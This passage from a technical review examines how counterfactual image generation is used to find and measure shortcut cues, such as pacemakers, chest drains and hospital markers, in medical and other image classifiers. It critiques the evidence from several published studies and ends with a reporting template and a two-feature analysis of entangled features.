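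The method also needs a dictionary of directions v₁, v₂, … in the embedding space. If people have labelled attributes such as hair colour, DiDAE can align directions with those labels. When nobody knows what to label, it can use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few directions from a long list. The coefficient c_k measures how strongly direction k is present in an image.

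To make counterfactuals for one image x, DiDAE proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the embedding z = Φ(x), and run the diffusion model in reverse to find the noise that would regenerate x. The noise carries details such as pose and layout.
2. Read off the coefficients c_k from the embedding.
3. For each direction k, move c_k to the highest or lowest value found in a validation set, whichever pushes towards the other class. The new embedding is z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) v_k.
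4. Decode z′ together with the original noise.

A linear approximation of the classifier, P(z) = wᵀz + b, determines which way to push z. The method is fast because no step needs a gradient. An earlier version, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), flipped the sign of each coefficient instead. The later paper dropped such fixed rules because they barely change some images and push others away from the data.

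When nobody has named a shortcut to test, DiDAE can search its whole dictionary for directions that change a classifier's answer. It first fits the linear imitation with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, leaving a few candidate directions. For every image and candidate, it calculates whether editing the image along that direction would flip the imitation's answer. If so, it decodes the edited image and runs the real classifier on it. The edit counts as a *verified flip* if the real classifier changes its answer and re-encoding the new image shows that c_k moved the intended way. DiDAE then ranks the directions by their number of verified flips and shows before-and-after pictures for each.

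Bender, Kunz and colleagues checked the ranking on a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, after planting water jets as a shortcut. The water jet ranked first, with 92 verified flips. Another direction, which an automatic tool had labelled "hertfordshire", flipped the linear imitation 309 times, second only to the water jet's 444, but only 4 of those flips were verified. Ranking by the calculation in embedding space alone would therefore have placed second a direction that has almost no effect on the classifier.

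The more interesting test used unaltered photographs of freight cars and passenger cars, with a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. The top direction changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. Rail tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti third. Earlier research had reported graffiti as a spurious cue for freight cars, but not rail tracks.

The tracks finding is less clear than its ranking implies. In the pictures, the direction corresponds to a view straight down a receding track, and the edit often removes the car altogether. The classifier then labels the empty track a freight car, but it has only two classes to choose from. Verification establishes that the intended coefficient moved but does not rule out that others moved too, so these images do not separate the effect of the tracks from the effect of removing the car. On real photographs with tracks,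 the classifier misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars. The first author also judged that tracks were spurious, without independent review.

DiDAE's results against other methods are mixed. On tumour slides where the hospital predicts the label, it made about 17 times as many counterfactuals per second as SCE, the diffusion-based search that blocks earlier changes to find new ones. On a synthetic data set it was about 2,400 times as fast. On the slides, 58% of DiDAE's counterfactuals flipped the class and passed a retest on an imitation of the classifier, compared with 43% for SCE. But its diversity score was only 0.08, so repeated attempts changed nearly the same things. On faces its diversity was much better (0.72, against SCE's 0.23), although far fewer of its counterfactuals passed (59% against 97%). The dictionary for the faces came from labelled attributes,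 including the planted cue, so that result is little evidence of whether DiDAE can find a cue nobody has named.

Because each direction has a roughly fixed meaning, a reviewer can judge a page of before-and-after pairs at once instead of every image separately. Bender, Kunz and colleagues compared the two approaches by retraining classifiers on the reviewed images. On the synthetic data, judging whole directions worked as well as judging single images, but on faces it lost about a third of the improvement because the directions there mixed several features.

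DiDAE can only find what its encoder and dictionary represent. If the encoder discards a faint device signature, no direction in the dictionary will correspond to it. Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that several directions passed verification but had names too noisy to act on.

### Expert audits

Chest X-ray classifiers for COVID-19 were an early target for such audits. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined seemingly accurate systems and concluded that they relied on confounds instead of signs of the disease. The audit combined explanation techniques with GANs, according to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*. Developers had often taken COVID-19 images from one group of hospitals and comparison images from another, so almost anything that differed between the hospitals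 predicted the diagnosis. One such cue is the metal token that radiographers place in the image to mark left or right.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at other hospitals is not enough to rule out a shortcut. The accuracy of these systems fell at new hospitals, but some shortcuts keep working there. If hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed, for example, a classifier that detects the patient's position will do well in all of them.

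In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023), DeGrave and a partly different team later studied five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. They generated counterfactual images for each classifier and asked dermatologists to identify the features that had changed. Some were features that dermatologists use, such as the mole's pigment pattern. Others were undesirable, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. But identifying a changed feature does not show how much it affects the classifier's output, particularly if the generator changed the pigment and the colour balance together.

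Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining*, went back to real X-rays to check the cues that their counterfactuals had suggested. Their model, DiffChest, learned from 515,704 chest X-rays and combines a diffusion model with a classifier for 193 findings. Both use the same code z of 512 numbers. To show how a patient's X-ray would look with a given finding, DiffChest computes

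z* = z + 0.3 w_t

where w_t contains the classifier's weights for that finding, and then decodes z*. The added vector is the same for every patient, so any differences between patients come from the rest of the image.

The audit had three steps. A radiologist first looked at generated X-rays and listed things that had appeared alongside the intended finding, such as ECG cables, catheters, and the wires that close the breastbone after heart surgery. An engineer who had not taken part in that step then selected real X-rays with the same findings. Finally, three radiologists checked 303 of these for the cues related to treatment and 159 for cues related to other illness. Some of the results for treatment-related cues were:

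| Finding in the X-ray | X-rays checked | Share with at least one listed cue | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial heart valve | 30 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Breathing tube | 30 | 94% | 0.87 |
| Heart failure | 30 | 82% | 0.73 |
| Fluid around the lung | 30 | 42% | 0.97 |
| Collapsed lung | 30 | 17% | 1.00 |
| Enlarged heart | 30 | 13% | 0.93 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between readers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The radiologists agreed well about tubes and wires but less about cues such as lung congestion or fluid, where kappa fell as low as 0.36.

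Han and colleagues conclude that DiffChest can identify confounds in the data. The study shows that the suggested cues occur in X-rays with those findings, but confounds must also be more common there than in other X-rays, and the tables include no comparison group. ECG cables on 40% of patients with fluid around the lung would predict nothing if 40% of all other patients had them too. A chest tube that appears in only a small share of X-rays with a collapsed lung could be a strong cue if it almost never appears in other X-rays. The high figure for heart failure is also hard to interpret, because its list of cues included an enlarged heart, which is an ordinary sign of the disease.

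Even a proper comparison group would not show that the classifier uses these cues. The generated X-rays do not show this either, because a generator trained on data from the same patients may add cables that do not affect the classifier's output.

### What people notice

An open search can fail even with perfect images if the people viewing them miss the shortcut or report one that does not exist. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three older kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for how strongly a model responds to a chosen concept, and rankings of the most relevant training images. They planted cues in image data, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and assumed a user who did not know what the cue was.

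None of the three was effective when the cue was unknown, and they did especially badly with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes indicated that a model depended on the planted cue when it did not. But *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes a common way to score different kinds of explanation on this task, claims in its subtitle that some may be effective.

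Adebayo and colleagues' results do not directly apply to counterfactual images, which they did not test. Counterfactuals could do better with blur, because a before-and-after pair can show a background becoming sharper if the generator can vary sharpness. But false alarms are at least as likely, since DiVE changed people's apparent sex even for a classifier without the bias.

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt et al., 2022) compared people given counterfactuals with a baseline group who saw only ordinary images and the classifier's predictions. Sixt and colleagues generated synthetic images so that they knew which attributes the classifier used, and asked 240 participants to identify those attributes. The baseline group did better than people given concept-based explanations and about as well overall as people given counterfactuals, although counterfactuals helped people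 identify some attributes more accurately. An auditor should therefore start by looking through real images sorted by the classifier's score, which takes little effort. Counterfactuals are most likely to justify the extra work when attributes always occur together in the real images, so that sorting cannot separate them.

In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists with 2 and 12 years of experience each assessed 240 positive predictions by a chest X-ray classifier, 40 for each of six findings. Half of the predictions were wrong. The radiologists saw every case twice, once with three kinds of heatmap and once with a counterfactual, shown as a short looping video in which the finding faded away. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

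A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. Radiologists' confidence in correct predictions was on average 0.15 points higher with counterfactuals than with heatmaps (p = 0.01). Their confidence in wrong predictions was 0.04 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57), so counterfactuals made them no better than heatmaps did at catching the classifier's mistakes. The study had no condition without explanations, so it does not show whether either kind helped.

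The results varied by finding. For lung masses, confidence rose by 0.25 points for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. The classifier sometimes mistook an implanted port (a small device for giving drugs) for a mass, and the video made this obvious by shrinking the port. For collapsed lungs, one radiologist came to believe the classifier was using the chest tube.

That second case shows why the confidence scores are a poor test of shortcut detection. If a patient has both a collapsed lung and a chest tube, a classifier that looks only at the tube gives the right answer. A radiologist who spots this should lose confidence in the prediction, but the study counted lower confidence in a correct prediction as a failure. The chest-tube remark is more relevant to an audit than the averages, but it remained one reader's suspicion.

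Expert ratings of realism do not show whether counterfactuals help people find an unknown shortcut. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, ophthalmologists and AI researchers judged diffusion counterfactuals to be realistic, but even an entirely realistic image can leave viewers unaware of a shortcut. A direct test would show experts unselected counterfactuals from classifiers with and without a planted shortcut, and count how often they name the right cue and how often they name one that the classifier ignores. Bender, Kunz and colleagues list a blinded study of unfiltered counterfactuals as future work.

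## Measuring reliance on a suspected shortcut

Once an auditor suspects a particular cue, they need to measure how much the classifier's output depends on it. Weng and colleagues designed FastDiME, their guided diffusion method, largely for this purpose.

### The procedure

A separate cue detector guides the edits. If the audited classifier guided them, every successful edit would change its output by design, whether or not it relied on the cue.

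1. Label a set of images for the cue, such as a pacemaker, and train the cue detector on them.
2. Assemble a test set with equal numbers of images in four groups: disease and cue, disease only, cue only, and neither.
3. For each test image x_i, generate a shortcut counterfactual x_i^c. It lacks the cue if x_i has it, and has the cue if x_i lacks it.
4. Run the audited classifier f on both versions and average the differences over the N images:

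mean absolute change = (1/N) Σ |f(x_i) − f(x_i^c)|

mean signed change = (1/N) Σ (f(x_i) − f(x_i^c))

The signed change is the original image's disease score minus the counterfactual's, so a positive value means the edit lowered the score. In one example from Weng and colleagues, removing a pacemaker lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.19, a signed change of +0.61. If a classifier uses pacemakers as evidence of disease, the signed change should be positive for images that lose a pacemaker and negative for images that gain one. The two groups need separate averages because their changes would otherwise cancel.

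For the medical images, Weng and colleagues trained the cue detector only on diseased patients. A detector trained on everyone could learn that enlarged hearts go with pacemakers, and might guide the generator to shrink the heart as well as remove the pacemaker.

### Why an accuracy gap proves less

Comparing the classifier's performance on different groups of real images is easier. Weng and colleagues did this too, using a classifier for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) whose training data linked the diagnosis perfectly to pacemakers. Its AUC was 0.98 on test images with the same link, but only 0.58 on the balanced test set. The classifier had clearly learned something that went with pacemakers in the training data, but that could have been something else, such as text markers, if those tend to appear on the same X-rays. Removing the pacemaker and leaving the text unchanged can separate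 the two explanations.

Comparing images with and without the cue can also miss a shortcut. Suppose a classifier's score is h + 0.3p, where h is the evidence from the heart and p is 1 if there is a pacemaker and 0 otherwise. Every patient with a pacemaker scores 0.3 higher, so the ranking within that group stays the same, and the AUC can be equal in the two groups. An edit that removed only the pacemaker from an image would reveal the shortcut, because the score would drop by 0.3.

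### The pacemaker example

To check that the test can measure reliance, Weng and colleagues ran it on their classifiers with planted shortcuts. The cue appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive training images and in 0%, 25% or 50% of the negative ones, respectively, so the last training set was balanced. The planted cues were pacemakers, chest drains, rulers in photographs of moles, and smiles as a cue for age.

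The last column below is the signed change for removing the cue minus the signed change for adding it, which equals the drop on removal plus the rise on addition. This column is not in their results.

| Task and cue | Positives with cue | AUC, same correlation / balanced test | Mean absolute change | Signed change, cue removed | Signed change, cue added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
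| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.26 | 0.66 |
| | 75% | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| | 50% | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 / 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.22 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| | 50% | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Malignant mole, ruler | 100% | 0.98 / 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.20 | 0.35 |
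| | 75% | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.09 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Age, smile | 100% | 0.98 / 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | −0.27 | 0.63 |
| | 75% | 0.91 / 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 50% | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

For pacemakers, the mean absolute change falls from 0.36 to 0.15 to 0.12 as the correlation weakens, so the test ranks the three classifiers correctly. But the balanced classifier still shows a change of 0.12, although its training data gave it no reason to use pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart. Its signed changes average close to zero because the edits raised some scores and lowered others by similar amounts. Redrawing part of an X-ray probably shifts the classifier's score slightly, whatever the edit was meant to do. Averaging absolute values includes all of these shifts in the measured reliance.

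A random disturbance inflates the mean absolute change a lot when the real effect is small and hardly at all when it is large, so subtracting 0.12 from 0.36 would be the wrong correction. If removing the pacemaker lowers every score by about 0.33, for example, a disturbance of 0.12 in either direction makes some drops larger and others smaller, and the average stays at about 0.33.

The chest drain results show that a raw mean absolute change can fail to distinguish a strong shortcut from none. The most biased drain classifier has a mean absolute change of 0.13, almost the same as the balanced pacemaker classifier's 0.12. But the drain classifier's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on balanced data, and its signed changes add up to 0.26, compared with 0.01 for the balanced pacemaker classifier.

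The signs of the score changes are more informative. In all eight biased classifiers, removing the cue and adding it move the score in opposite directions, as they should if the classifier relies on the cue. In all four balanced classifiers, both edits move the score in the same direction. For example, the balanced age classifier gives a lower score whether an edit removes a smile or adds one, so editing itself seems to have a small effect there.

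The drain result is also asymmetric, since adding a drain raised the score by 0.22 but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. This is probably because FastDiME often failed to remove the drain. In a separate test on images that contained the cue, the edits changed the cue detector's confidence by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains. Some images may also have been in the wrong group, because Weng and colleagues had no drain labels for patients without the disease and used a network's predictions instead. A small effect is therefore evidence against a shortcut only if there is evidence that the edit changed the cue.

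The results have no confidence intervals, so the smaller averages could be due to chance. The balanced pacemaker test set has 388 X-rays, or 194 for each direction of editing. If the individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.2, each signed average would have a 95% interval of about ±0.03. The balanced classifier's −0.01 and −0.02 would then be indistinguishable from zero, and the −0.03 for adding a pacemaker at 75% would be nearly or completely so. The 0.40 would be much too large to explain by chance.

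### RoentMod: one disease as a shortcut for another

The cue can also be a second disease. Many chest X-ray classifiers score a dozen or more findings at once, and a patient with one finding often has others, so a classifier may learn to raise all its scores for anyone who looks ill. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) looked for this by adding a single disease to normal X-rays and recording the scores for all the other diseases.

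RoentMod edits images according to a text prompt, such as "left upper lobe mass", so it needs no cue detector. It combines RoentGen, a version of Stable Diffusion trained on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, with standard software for altering an existing image. It requires no further training and takes less than two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

Cooke and colleagues checked the edits before using them. They added each of eight findings to 100 normal X-rays, making 800 images, and gave half to each of two readers. The readers judged 93% of the images realistic. Six of the findings were present in 89% to 99% of the images that should have shown them. Emphysema and lung nodules were present in only 76% and 70%, so the researchers left them out of the later tests. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, which the researchers say may have made the ratings too favourable.

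The stress test used four publicly available classifiers. Each normal X-ray had six edited versions, one per finding. Because the classifiers' probability scores are distributed differently, Cooke and colleagues converted each score to a percentile of that classifier's scores across the data set, and reported the median change.

Adding one disease changed every classifier's scores for the others. ElixrB, a large model from Google, was affected most. Its scores for pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung tissue) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another large model, was affected least overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every finding by 20 to 58 points. Of two smaller classifiers with the same architecture, the one trained on a single hospital's data was affected less than the one trained on several collections.

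These numbers are not comparable with the changes in confidence that Weng and colleagues report, because when nearly all the scores for a condition are close to zero, a tiny increase in probability can move an image up by many percentiles. This may be true of hernia, which appears in about 0.3% of the X-rays in one of the data sets.

The edits also added findings that were not in the prompts. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images that were supposed to show only pulmonary edema, which makes medical sense, but also in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings. When a classifier gives such an image a higher score for an enlarged heart, it may be right. Using the median reduces this problem somewhat, because a side effect in a third of the images cannot by itself move the median far.

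A more serious problem is that the stress test has no control edit. It compares untouched X-rays with images that have passed through a diffusion model, so the processing itself may cause some of the change in the classifiers' predictions. Both large models tended to predict pulmonary edema whichever finding RoentMod had added. This could be a shortcut, but the same pattern would appear if the models misclassified faint traces of the generator as fluid. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that changes invisible to human readers may have affected the test. Running RoentMod on the same X-rays with a prompt for a normal chest would help measure this effect.

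### Correcting the classifier with RoentMod images

Cooke and colleagues then trained a classifier on 65,315 real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 136,000 synthetic ones. RoentMod made the synthetic images by adding one finding at a time to generated normal X-rays. An image made to show edema might also show an enlarged heart, so for each finding not in the prompt, the researchers set the training target to the share of such images in which the readers had seen that finding. The target could therefore be 0.4, for example, instead of 0 or 1.

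They compared the new classifier with an existing one trained only on real NIH images. Each cell gives the existing classifier's AUC first and the new one's second.

| Finding | NIH (same source) | MIMIC (RoentGen's source) | PadChest (Spain) | CheXpert (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Pulmonary edema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
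| Fluid around the lung | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.91 | no label |
| Lung mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

The new classifier did better in 21 of the 23 comparisons. The exceptions were lung masses in the MIMIC and PadChest data, where its AUC was slightly lower. Its AUC for pneumonia was still not much better than guessing, at 0.55 on MIMIC and 0.57 on CheXpert.

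When the stress test was repeated, the new classifier reacted much less to unrelated findings. It still predicted pneumonia more often after a mass was added, and an enlarged heart more often after edema was added, than the readers' judgements justified. It had also developed a milder tendency to underestimate a finding when another was present, because every synthetic training image was supposed to add only one disease.

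It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from removing shortcuts. The existing classifier was a ready-made model with its own training procedure, so the synthetic images were not the only difference between the two classifiers. RoentGen had also learned from MIMIC, so its images may have passed on information about a second hospital's patients. The repeated stress test is weak evidence too, because RoentMod produced both the training and test images, and the classifier may have learned to handle RoentMod's output in particular. A fairer comparison would train the same network twice with the same number of synthetic images, but label the added diseases correctly in only one run.

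### RadEdit: removing the disease and keeping the cue

FastDiME removes the pacemaker and leaves the heart unchanged. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor et al., 2023) instead removes the disease and keeps the cue. A classifier that detects collapsed lungs should change its prediction once the lung looks healthy. If it still predicts a collapsed lung, it must be responding to something the edit left in place, such as the chest drain.

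A text prompt alone is too blunt for this edit. Pérez-García and colleagues found that LANCE, an earlier method that uses only prompts, could remove chest drains when asked to remove disease, because drains and disease had gone together in the diffusion model's training data. RadEdit therefore uses two masks. The *edit mask* marks the area that should change, and the *keep mask* marks the area that must not. At each denoising step, the method does the following:

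1. Follow the text prompt strongly inside the edit mask.
2. Let the model denoise everything outside the edit mask without a prompt.
3. Restore the original inside the keep mask.

Some of the image lies in neither mask. The model can adjust this area to fit the edit, which avoids the hard edges that earlier methods left around a single mask.

Pérez-García and colleagues applied RadEdit to two classifiers with suspected shortcuts. One was trained to recognise COVID-19 on data in which the positive and negative X-rays came from different hospitals. In their example, this classifier still reported COVID-19 after RadEdit had removed the signs of the disease but kept the hospital's markers. The other classifier still reported a collapsed lung after RadEdit had repaired the lung but kept the chest drain. They also tested a network that outlines the lungs. When they added abnormalities that were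 missing from its training data, it outlined the lungs incorrectly.

The test has a weakness similar to FastDiME's. If some of the disease remains after the edit, the classifier may be correct to still predict it, so someone who knows the disease has to check that the edit has removed all of it.

Each test can also miss reliance that the other finds. For example, a classifier might report a collapsed lung when an image shows either a collapsed lung or a drain. For a patient with both, removing the drain doesn't change the answer, because the lung is still collapsed, so FastDiME's test would find no reliance in that patient. RadEdit's test would find it, because the drain alone keeps the answer positive. FastDiME's test could find it in patients who have a drain and a healthy lung. Weng and colleagues include such patients in their balanced test set, but average their results with those of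 the other patients. Reporting the signed changes separately for patients with and without the disease would reveal this reliance.

RadEdit relies on the cue and the disease being in mostly separate parts of the image. A drain that runs through the collapsed part of the lung is difficult to mask, and a cue spread over the whole X-ray cannot be masked. Automatic masks often fit poorly around small abnormalities such as a collapsed lung. Cooke and colleagues object that drawing a region for every image makes the method hard to use at scale. The keep mask also protects the image less than it appears to, because RadEdit edits an autoencoder's compressed version of the image, which loses some detail.

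### Deep structural causal models

A patient's age or sex has no definite place in the image, so a mask cannot isolate it as it can a drain. A *deep structural causal model* handles such variables by combining a generator with an assumed causal diagram. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues built one for chest X-rays in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023). The model's variables are age, sex, race and fluid around the lung. In the assumed diagram, all four affect the image, and age also affects whether there is fluid.

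The generator is a variational autoencoder with several layers of latent codes. Given a code z and the patient's variables a, it produces an average μ and a spread σ for each pixel, and the pixel's value is

x = μ(z, a) + σ(z, a) · u

where u is whatever the average did not capture. An edit then takes three steps:

1. *Abduction*: infer z from the X-ray and calculate u = (x − μ(z, a)) / σ(z, a).
2. *Action*: replace a with the new values ã, for example by making the patient 20 years older.
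3. *Prediction*: compute the new image, μ(z, ã) + σ(z, ã) · u.

The edited image keeps the same z and u, which encode everything specific to the patient. Keeping u also preserves image detail that an ordinary autoencoder would lose.

Age affects disease in this model, so making a patient older may also give them fluid around the lung. To test whether a classifier uses age directly, an auditor needs to hold the disease fixed, which the model also allows.

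De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues measured whether the edits worked by running separate predictors on the edited images. At first the images only partly reflected the new values. After an edit to race, the race predictor reached an AUC of only about 0.58. Further training, which rewarded edits that the predictors could detect, raised this to 0.87. For edits to disease, the AUC rose from about 0.72 to 0.98, and the average error after edits to age fell from about 10 years to 6.6. Some of this improvement may come from fitting the images to the predictors, since they were part of the training objective.

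These experiments test the edited images, not a classifier's shortcuts. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses a deep structural causal model to measure a classifier's reliance on the view, the direction from which the X-ray was taken. In the model's causal diagram, age affects fluid around the lung, which affects the view, as might happen if sicker patients are X-rayed in bed. Changing the view therefore does not change the fluid.

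The study measures reliance on the view by the classifier's change rate, which was 0.593 with the strongest bias in the training data. Adding view-flipped X-rays to the training data reduced it to 0.115, which the study describes as close to the level without bias. As in the pacemaker experiment, that level is apparently not zero.

The main limitation, as De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn, is that any conclusion depends on the assumed causal diagram being correct. They assume that no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables. If the hospital influences both the view and the disease but is missing from the diagram, the generator may change traces of the hospital whenever it changes the view. The auditor would then attribute the classifier's reaction to the wrong cue.

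### Controls and a reporting template

All these tests use one network to examine another. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that this makes it difficult to separate the classifier's behaviour from what the generator has learned about normal images. Their method uses no generator. Given a healthy image, it finds a similar one that the classifier labels diseased, identifies the pixels sufficient for that label, and moves a patch of the healthy image towards those pixel values until the label changes. The auditor can choose the patch, and the same input always gives the same result. But changing a patch's brightness does not produce a pacemaker, so a changed label shows that the classifier is sensitive to that area, not that it uses the device. The method is therefore better suited to quickly checking a location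 than to measuring reliance on a cue.

An auditor who does use a generator can measure its contribution with a control edit. The simplest is to add noise to the image and denoise it without guidance, as in the reconstruction check for class counterfactuals. With a method that edits only a small area, it is better to redraw an area of the same size where there is no cue, such as the opposite side of the chest. If x_i^0 is the control version, the effect of the cue on image i is

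[f(x_i) − f(x_i^c)] − [f(x_i) − f(x_i^0)] = f(x_i^0) − f(x_i^c)

The original image cancels out of the calculation, so the auditor only needs to compare the control version with the counterfactual. This comparison removes the average effect of the processing if both edits disturb the image to a similar degree.

The control edit cannot replace a reference model, which is a classifier of the same design trained on data without the correlation. A generator may change the heart whenever it removes a pacemaker, and a control edit that does not change the heart will not reveal this. A sound reference model should also react to the changed heart, so its result shows how large an effect the edits produce without a shortcut. An auditor who has only a finished commercial product and no suitable training data may be unable to obtain a reference model, and should then make a weaker claim about the shortcut.

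To estimate an interval for the effect, the auditor can randomly sample patients from the test set with replacement, matching the original number of patients, and recalculate the effect. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The auditor should sample patients rather than images because several X-rays of one person are not independent evidence. Using the same samples for the audited classifier and the reference model gives an interval for the difference between their effects. These intervals reflect only chance in the choice of patients, so the auditor should also repeat the edits with new random noise and train the reference model several times.

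The following template applies these points to the most biased pacemaker classifier:

| Item | What to report | Pacemaker test |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Numbers of patients and images, with and without the cue and the disease | 388 X-rays, balanced across the four groups |
| Reference model | The same design trained without the correlation, and the number of training runs | A classifier trained with pacemakers in half of each class |
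| Control edit | The score change from a comparable edit that leaves the cue alone, and proof that the real edit changed the cue | No control edit; removal changed the cue detector's confidence by 0.76 on a separate set of 202 X-rays |
| Effect size | Signed changes for removal and addition, beside those of the reference model | Removal lowered the score by 0.40 and addition raised it by 0.26; in the reference model, removal raised it by 0.01 and addition by 0.02 |
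| Interval | A 95% interval for each effect and for the difference from the reference model | None |

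## When the generator changes correlated features together

Entanglement can lead an auditor to suspect a shortcut that the classifier does not use, for example if the generator adds a pacemaker whenever the search enlarges a heart. It can also hide a real shortcut, because the counterfactuals for a classifier that uses only the pacemaker may show a convincingly enlarged heart as well.

### A two-feature example

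Suppose each image consists of only two numbers, the strength of a disease sign s (such as the width of the heart) and the strength of a cue c (such as how visible a pacemaker is). Both have a variance of 1 in the training data, and their correlation is 0.9. The covariance matrix, written row by row, is

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

The generator is linear, g(z) = Az, with independent latent coordinates of variance 1. It reproduces the data perfectly if AAᵀ = Σ, the data covariance. The classifier's score is w₁s + w₂c, so its gradient is w = (w₁, w₂). A gradient step in latent space changes the image in the direction JJᵀw, where J is the generator's Jacobian. Here J = A, so that direction is Σw.

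A classifier that uses only the disease sign has w = (1, 0), and its counterfactual changes the image by (1, 0.9). A classifier that uses only the cue has w = (0, 1), and its counterfactual changes the image by (0.9, 1). The cosine similarity of the two changes is 1.8/1.81, or 0.994.

| Correlation | Change, classifier uses only the sign | Change, classifier uses only the cue | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
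| 0.9 | (1, 0.9) | (0.9, 1) | 0.994 | 6° |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.8 | 37° |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 90° |

At a correlation of 0.9, the counterfactual images for a sound classifier are nearly the same as those for one that relies entirely on the shortcut. Inspecting more images doesn't help, because every image changes in the same direction.

The images can even mislead an auditor about the sign of the cue's weight. With w = (1, −0.5), the classifier treats the cue as evidence against disease. But the image still changes by (0.55, 0.4), so the cue gets stronger as the patient looks sicker, and an auditor would conclude that the classifier treats the cue as evidence for disease.

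In principle, an auditor who knew Σ could recover the weights by multiplying the observed change by Σ⁻¹, but this magnifies small errors. If the true change is (1, 0.9) and the auditor measures it as (1, 1), the recovered weights are (0.53, 0.53), which suggests that the classifier uses both features equally. A measurement of (1, 1.1) gives (0.05, 1.05), which suggests that it uses the cue almost exclusively.

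Changing one feature at a time works much better. Raising the cue by 1 while keeping the sign fixed raises the score by exactly w₂, which is 0 for the sound classifier and 1 for the one that uses the shortcut. A class counterfactual search rarely makes this change by itself, because it requires moving the latent code 2.3 times as far as a change of (0.9, 1), which raises the cue by the same amount. The auditor therefore has to impose the change, as in a shortcut counterfactual, and read the classifier's output.

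In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) prove a version of the zero-correlation case. Their method trains a generator so that a few latent coordinates have as much influence as possible on the classifier's output, while all the coordinates together still reproduce the data. For a linear classifier and uncorrelated features of equal variance, they show that the influential coordinate points in the direction of the classifier's weight vector. On correlated data, the same objective with a linear generator would favour the direction Σw instead, so this method would have the same ambiguity.

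When attributes change together, it is hard to determine afterwards which ones the classifier uses. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) reports that the same three attributes kept changing together in GAN counterfactuals for a classifier that separates men from women, and examines the training examples for an explanation. Most faces with any combination of the three belonged to women. Eyeglasses alone were more common among men, but eyeglasses together with the other two attributes were more common among women. These counts establish that the combination is a confound, but not that the classifier uses all three attributes. A classifier that used only one could lead to similar images if the GAN linked them.

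### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have had a parallel dispute about Shapley values, a game theory concept used to divide a model's output among its features. The features become known one at a time, and each gets credit for the resulting change in output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The dispute is about how to calculate the output while some features are still unknown.

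*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to fill in unknown features. The *interventional* value fills them in without regard to the known features, which breaks any correlation between the known and the unknown. The *observational* value fills them in with values that usually accompany the known features.

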